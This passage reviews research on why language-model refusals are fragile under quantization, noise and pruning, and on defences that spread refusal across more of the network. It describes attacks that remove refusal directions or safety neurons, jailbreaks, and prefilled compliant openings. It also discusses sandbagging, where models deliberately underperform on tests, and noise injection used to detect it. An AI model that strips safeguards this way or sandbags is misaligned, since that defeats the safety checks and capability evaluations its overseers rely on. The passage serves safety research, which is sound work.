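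Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, quantized only the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values that attention reuses from earlier tokens. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. At low precision, refusals could drop sharply with little increase in perplexity. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by 3%.

Other results go the opposite way. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often models refuse harmless questions. After quantization to 4 bits, this rate rose by 22 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5 in Llama-3.2-1B, but fell by 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7 in SmolLM2-360M. The average across all the models rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%.

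Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models with their 4-bit copies in two settings. In one, the reply to a harmful request already began with a few compliant words, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the model received jailbreak prompts, which try to get around its refusals, and chose its own opening. The likelihood loss is the average fall in the log-probability of each token in the original model's own harmless replies:

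| Model | Likelihood loss at 4 bits | Change in harmful replies, compliant opening given | Change in compliance with jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.144 | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.038 | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.138 | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant. Llama lost the least likelihood but had the largest change in refusals, which increased. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Within Qwen2.5-3B, the format that lost the most likelihood left harmful replies almost unchanged. Quantization can evidently change refusals substantially with little change in general measures, but it doesn't consistently make models more compliant.

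### Random changes of the same size

Kaya also tested whether any change as large as the rounding error would have the same effect. Kaya replaced the real rounding errors in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with six random substitutes per model, three made by shuffling the real errors among neighboring weights and three made of random noise of matching size. The models with substitute errors lost as much likelihood as the 4-bit copies or somewhat more. On average, harmful replies rose by 0.4 points in Qwen and compliance with jailbreaks fell by 1.1 points in Llama, but neither change was clearly different from zero.

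Random damage of this size therefore doesn't reduce refusals on average. This matches the arithmetic for independent errors spread over many contributions. But individual substitutes had sizable effects, which in Llama ranged from 7.3 points less compliance to 6.5 points more.

Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated shift in both models, to −3.0 points in Qwen and +3.7 in Llama, though neither figure is significant on its own. Scaling the error from −1 to 2 times its original size changed behavior almost in proportion. With the error at half its original size, Llama's compliance with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower, while its likelihood loss was only 0.005.

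Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error. The results support this insofar as the direction of the shift isn't a general tendency of the model, but they don't show that rounding does a different kind of damage from random noise. The six results for Llama have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build's drop of 10 points is less than two standard deviations from their mean, so it could be another draw from the same distribution.

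Larger amounts of noise may have a different effect. Kaya cites Peng and colleagues, who found that random changes to the weights left average safety intact until the changes exceeded a certain size, and Shahani and colleagues, who found that adding noise to a model's internal activity eroded its safeguards. Neither study matched the noise to a quantizer's error.

Part of the apparent gap between safety and ability comes from how researchers measure them. A refusal rate counts decisions, while the ability measures, likelihood and text similarity, average over many tokens. Counting individual decisions shows that abilities change too. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score replies so that developers can train other models on the better ones. Quantizing them to 4 bits changed many of their choices between two replies, but their accuracy changed little because choices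 changed in both directions. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed the judged outcome on 3% to 10% of prompts without a significant change in the overall rate. None of these studies makes a fair comparison, which would count reversed decisions for both safety and ability among decisions that started with similar margins.

### Adding noise to models made to underperform

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, offers a different comparison because the suppressed behavior is an ability. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2024) tested the effect of adding increasing amounts of random noise to models' weights. Noise steadily lowered the scores of ordinary models, but small amounts often raised the scores of sandbagging ones. In one setting, noise restored the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about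 120 billion parameters, which had been underperforming without being told to.

Password-locked models, which are trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, provided a control. With the password present, there was no underperformance for noise to disrupt, and noise did not improve the scores.

Tice and colleagues suggest that noise breaks the mechanism that makes a sandbagging model underperform, while leaving its ability partly intact. Suppose a model's knowledge adds 6 to the margin of the right answer over a wrong one, and sandbagging subtracts 8. The margin is −2, so the model answers wrongly. If noise weakens both contributions by 20%, the margin is −1.6 and the answer stays wrong. If it weakens the knowledge by 20% and the sandbagging by 50%, the margin becomes 4.8 − 4 = 0.8 and the right answer returns. In this example, the sandbagging has to lose a larger share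 of its strength than the knowledge does, so a close balance is not enough for recovery.

Suppression loses more, possibly because it depends on a longer chain of steps, such as reading an instruction, working out the right answer and then avoiding it. Noise could break that chain at any point, including the reading of the instruction, without weakening whatever lowers the right answer at the output.

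Noise would also improve scores somewhat even if suppression were no more fragile than the ability beneath it. A model that avoids the right answer on four-option questions can score close to 0%, and noise that reduces it to guessing raises the score to 25%. Where the wrong answer wins by a margin of only 2, noise with a standard deviation of 2 would make the right answer win 16% of the time. Taking the best of many noise settings also favors lucky results, and a model already performing at its best has less room to benefit from luck. None of these effects easily explains a return to full performance, so the Mistral Large result is the strongest evidence that suppression can fail before the ability beneath it.

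The effect was less dependable in later tests. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* describes a small replication with Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics, in which the noise restored performance for some random seeds but not others. Each seed was meant to fix the pattern of the noise so that only its size changed. The direction of a random change therefore seems to matter here, as it did in Kaya's experiments.

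*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that noise injection was unreliable on models trained to underperform covertly, and that it affected them less than models prompted to underperform. It also couldn't distinguish sandbagging from innocent underperformance, such as when a model needs a better prompt to show what it can do. The study covered only ten models, but its results are a reason not to assume that trained suppression breaks as easily as prompted suppression.

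### What the rival explanations predict

Cancellation is one of several possible reasons why safety might be fragile. Each makes a prediction that could set it apart:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Contributions for and against refusal nearly cancel | When a change weakens only the promoters, refusals with a higher ratio fail before other behaviors with the same margin |
| Refusal depends on few parts | Removing a few chosen parts ends refusal, while removing as many at random hardly affects it |
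| Refusal acts mainly on the first words | Damage changes how replies begin and has little effect once the opening is fixed |
| Refusals win by small margins | The narrowest refusals break first, and other decisions with equally small margins break just as often |

#### Few parts

The pruning results fit well with the idea that refusal is concentrated in a small part of the network, since removing a small set of chosen neurons ends most refusals. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found more evidence by copying blocks of weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training. Most of the refusal that transferred came from feedforward layers, and all six searches for the most useful block picked one from the middle of the network.

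Concentration alone doesn't predict which compressed models will lose their refusals. In Kadadekar's study, neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this was true both of builds that failed and of builds that didn't. For the key-value cache, Xu and colleagues found a better predictor, which is whether the channels that carry refusals overlap with unusually large values. A rounding grid has to stretch to cover those values, which leaves coarser steps for everything that shares the grid. Xu and colleagues also report that refusal is concentrated in some models and distributed in others, depending on post-training rather than architecture. Using their diagnosis to guide quantization recovered up to 97% of the lost safety without retraining.

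Copying in more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusal of malicious prompts, which also looks like cancellation. Those blocks might contain components that suppress refusal, but they might also work badly because the surrounding layers send them inputs they never received in training.

#### First words

Kaya cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues showing that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. Llama's shift fits this finding, since the difference between the original and the 4-bit copy shrank from 10.3 points to a statistically insignificant 1.3 when Kaya forced replies to the same jailbreak prompts to begin with "Sure, here is". Qwen2.5-3B's copy, by contrast, differed significantly from the original only when a compliant opening was already in place, so the damage must have affected what the model does after the first words.

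Kadadekar found that builds with weakened refusal also tended to lose their standard opening phrases and start their replies in more varied ways. Damage to the opening could explain this, but a model that refuses less often will use its refusal phrases less often whatever the cause.

#### Small margins

Small margins predict many reversals in other kinds of decisions. In *The Vulnerability Window*, 89% to 100% of the choices that quantization reversed had small margins. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found the same pattern in models that call software tools. Quantization mostly increased the mistakes a model already made, and only 0.18% of the failures were new. The paper attributes this to a small shift in the logits favoring whichever alternative was already closest.

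*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measured this directly in a small model that makes decisions in a single pass. It describes the margin after compression, m′, as a linear function of the original margin m:

m′ = c·m + b + scatter

Wu and colleagues proposed that c is usually below 1, meaning that quantization shrinks margins. Shrinking alone can't reverse a decision, so reversals must come from the offset b or the scatter. In this model, 4-bit quantization gave c = 1.01, b = −0.43 and a scatter with a standard deviation of 1.30. A margin of 0.3 then becomes −0.13 on average, while a margin of 5 becomes 4.62, which is 3.6 standard deviations from a reversal. Across the kinds of damage tested, a reversed decision had started with a smaller margin than an unreversed one 72% to 99% of the time.

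Kaya cites a comparison by Razan and Shivam in which quantization broke the refusals that had the smallest margins in the original model. Random noise of the same kind would be expected to cause fewer reversals than quantization did, so small margins did not fully explain the result.

#### Cancellation

The evidence for cancellation in these experiments is indirect. Unequal effects on promoters and suppressors would explain why one build refuses more and another less, but so would strengthening or weakening a single promoter. Any margin that changes smoothly with the weights would also show Kaya's near-proportional response to the size of the error, with or without cancellation.

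Measurements of the refusal direction are also inconclusive. In every quantized build Kadadekar examined, the direction's cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.97, even in builds that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya measured how far each model's state lay along that direction. The value was lower in the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B than in the original, but it also fell in several builds whose behavior didn't change. Either result could arise if the damage affected contributions that act after the point of measurement, and neither study separated those contributions by sign.

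Some models contain heads that suppress refusal, but Oskin found heavy cancellation in ordinary predictions too, so these heads don't show that refusal is more closely balanced. In the chat models Weng and colleagues measured, post-training had made the feedforward layers' contributions more one-sided in favor of refusal. None of these studies compares refusals and ordinary decisions that have equal margins but different ratios.

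### Training models to refuse through more parts

Two defenses from 2026 try to make refusal depend on more parts of the network. Both disable the parts a model normally uses to refuse and train it to refuse without them.

#### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong borrowed the term "fail-closed" from engineering, where it describes a system that defaults to the safe state when something breaks. In their tests on four ordinary chat models, removing a single refusal direction was enough to make the model comply with roughly half to nine tenths of harmful requests. Their training runs for ten rounds. Each round has three steps:

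1. Find a direction in the current model's internal state that controls refusal.
2. Remove that direction and all those found earlier whenever the model processes a harmful request.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original's.

The final model runs with nothing removed. The table gives the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak, and the share of 50 harmless but alarming-sounding requests that each model answered:

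| Model | Jailbreak success before | After | Harmless requests answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Accuracy on general tasks fell by less than one point in every model. The training takes about twice as much computation per step as ordinary fine-tuning. An existing defense that disturbs the model's internal state during training was nearly as effective against jailbreaks, which succeeded 2.1% of the time on average, compared with 1.6% with this training. The difference was not quite statistically significant. But models trained with the existing defense answered fewer harmless requests, 78% compared with 89% when the average also includes everyday instructions.

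The results on Llama3-8B are the best evidence that the method creates separate routes to refusal. Removing all ten directions from the trained model raised its compliance with harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a variant that disabled just the newest direction in each round, the same removal raised compliance to 97%. Jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58%, but none shut down all five. The other five were barely active on any prompt, so the model may also refuse through mechanisms that a single direction can't describe.

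Damage to neurons also became less selective. The trained models complied with 85% of harmful requests only after losing about 19% of their accuracy, and the trained Llama3-8B still hadn't reached that level after losing nearly 25%.

#### Addition by Subtraction

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, apply the idea to neurons. They identify the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless versions of the same request. During preference training with DPO, they switch these neurons off in stages, starting with the most important, so the model has to learn to refuse through others. At the end they switch the original neurons back on. They train on 1,000 preference pairs and 1,000 harmless examples.

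They tested the training on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters by searching each trained model for its safety neurons again and removing them. On a scale from 0 for safe replies to 1 for fully harmful ones, this attack scored 0.71–0.81 on the original models and 0.11–0.33 on the trained ones. Tripling the number of removal rounds raised the trained models' scores only to 0.25–0.39. The training also helped against attacks it hadn't targeted. Scores for removing the refusal direction fell from 0.57–0.80 to 0.05–0.30, and the average success rate of ten ways of rewording harmful requests fell from 42–69% to 13–33%.

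The harmful side effects were small. Gemma-2-2B refused 4 of 100 harmless but alarming-sounding requests, up from 2, and the other models refused no more than before. Most general test scores changed by less than 3 points, and the largest fall was 3.7, while scores on a truthfulness test rose by 9 to 14 points. The 100 requests were new to the models, but the training data included 150 others from the same collection, which may have kept unnecessary refusals low.

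In controls on Gemma-2-2B, the removal attack scored 0.71 on the original model and 0.52 after the same safety training with no neurons switched off. Switching off random neurons gave 0.50, and switching off the safety neurons gave 0.23. The extra training therefore accounts for about 40% of the drop from 0.71 to 0.23, and most of the rest depends on disabling the neurons that the model had been using to refuse. Switching off all the safety neurons at the start was less effective, with a score of 0.38.

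#### Which explanation do the defenses support?

Both defenses fit the view that refusal is fragile because it depends on few parts. Spreading it over more parts made it harder to remove, even when the attacker looked for the new parts. However, the training could also have widened the margin or reduced the cancellation.

If training switches off the +6 promoter in the refusal with contributions of +6, +4, −5 and −4, the margin falls from 1 to −5. If the model then learns new promotion worth 6, the margin returns to 1, and switching the old promoter back on raises it to 7. The gross contribution is now 25, so its ratio to the margin has fallen from 19 to about 3.6. Losing 10% of the promotion would originally have reduced the margin to zero, but now reduces it only to 5.4. The added promotion makes refusal less concentrated, increases its margin and reduces the relative cancellation, so any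 of the three could explain the better robustness.

The random-neuron control doesn't distinguish between them either, because switching off neurons that contribute nothing to refusal leaves the margin at 1, so the training has no lost promotion to replace. After fail-closed training, the share of harmless requests answered fell by 26 points in Llama2-7B and 24 points in Gemma2-9B, which suggests that some of the new promotion favors refusal in general.

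Coalson and Hong's training lowered average compliance from 49.6% to 21.7% when models were given an affirmative opening to a harmful reply. After training, compliance was at most 5.5% in three of the five models but stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% in Llama3-8B, where removing ten directions had almost no effect. Having several routes to refusal at the start of a reply evidently doesn't ensure that a model can still refuse after it has begun to comply.

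Neither study measured the promoters and suppressors of refusal before and after training. To tell the other explanations apart, researchers could weaken the refusal signal in a trained model until its margin matches the original's, then apply the same damage to both. If the trained model still holds up better, a larger margin can't be the reason. They could then add up the positive and negative contributions separately in each model to see whether the ratio had changed. Comparing models with similar ratios would test whether spreading refusal over more parts helps by itself.
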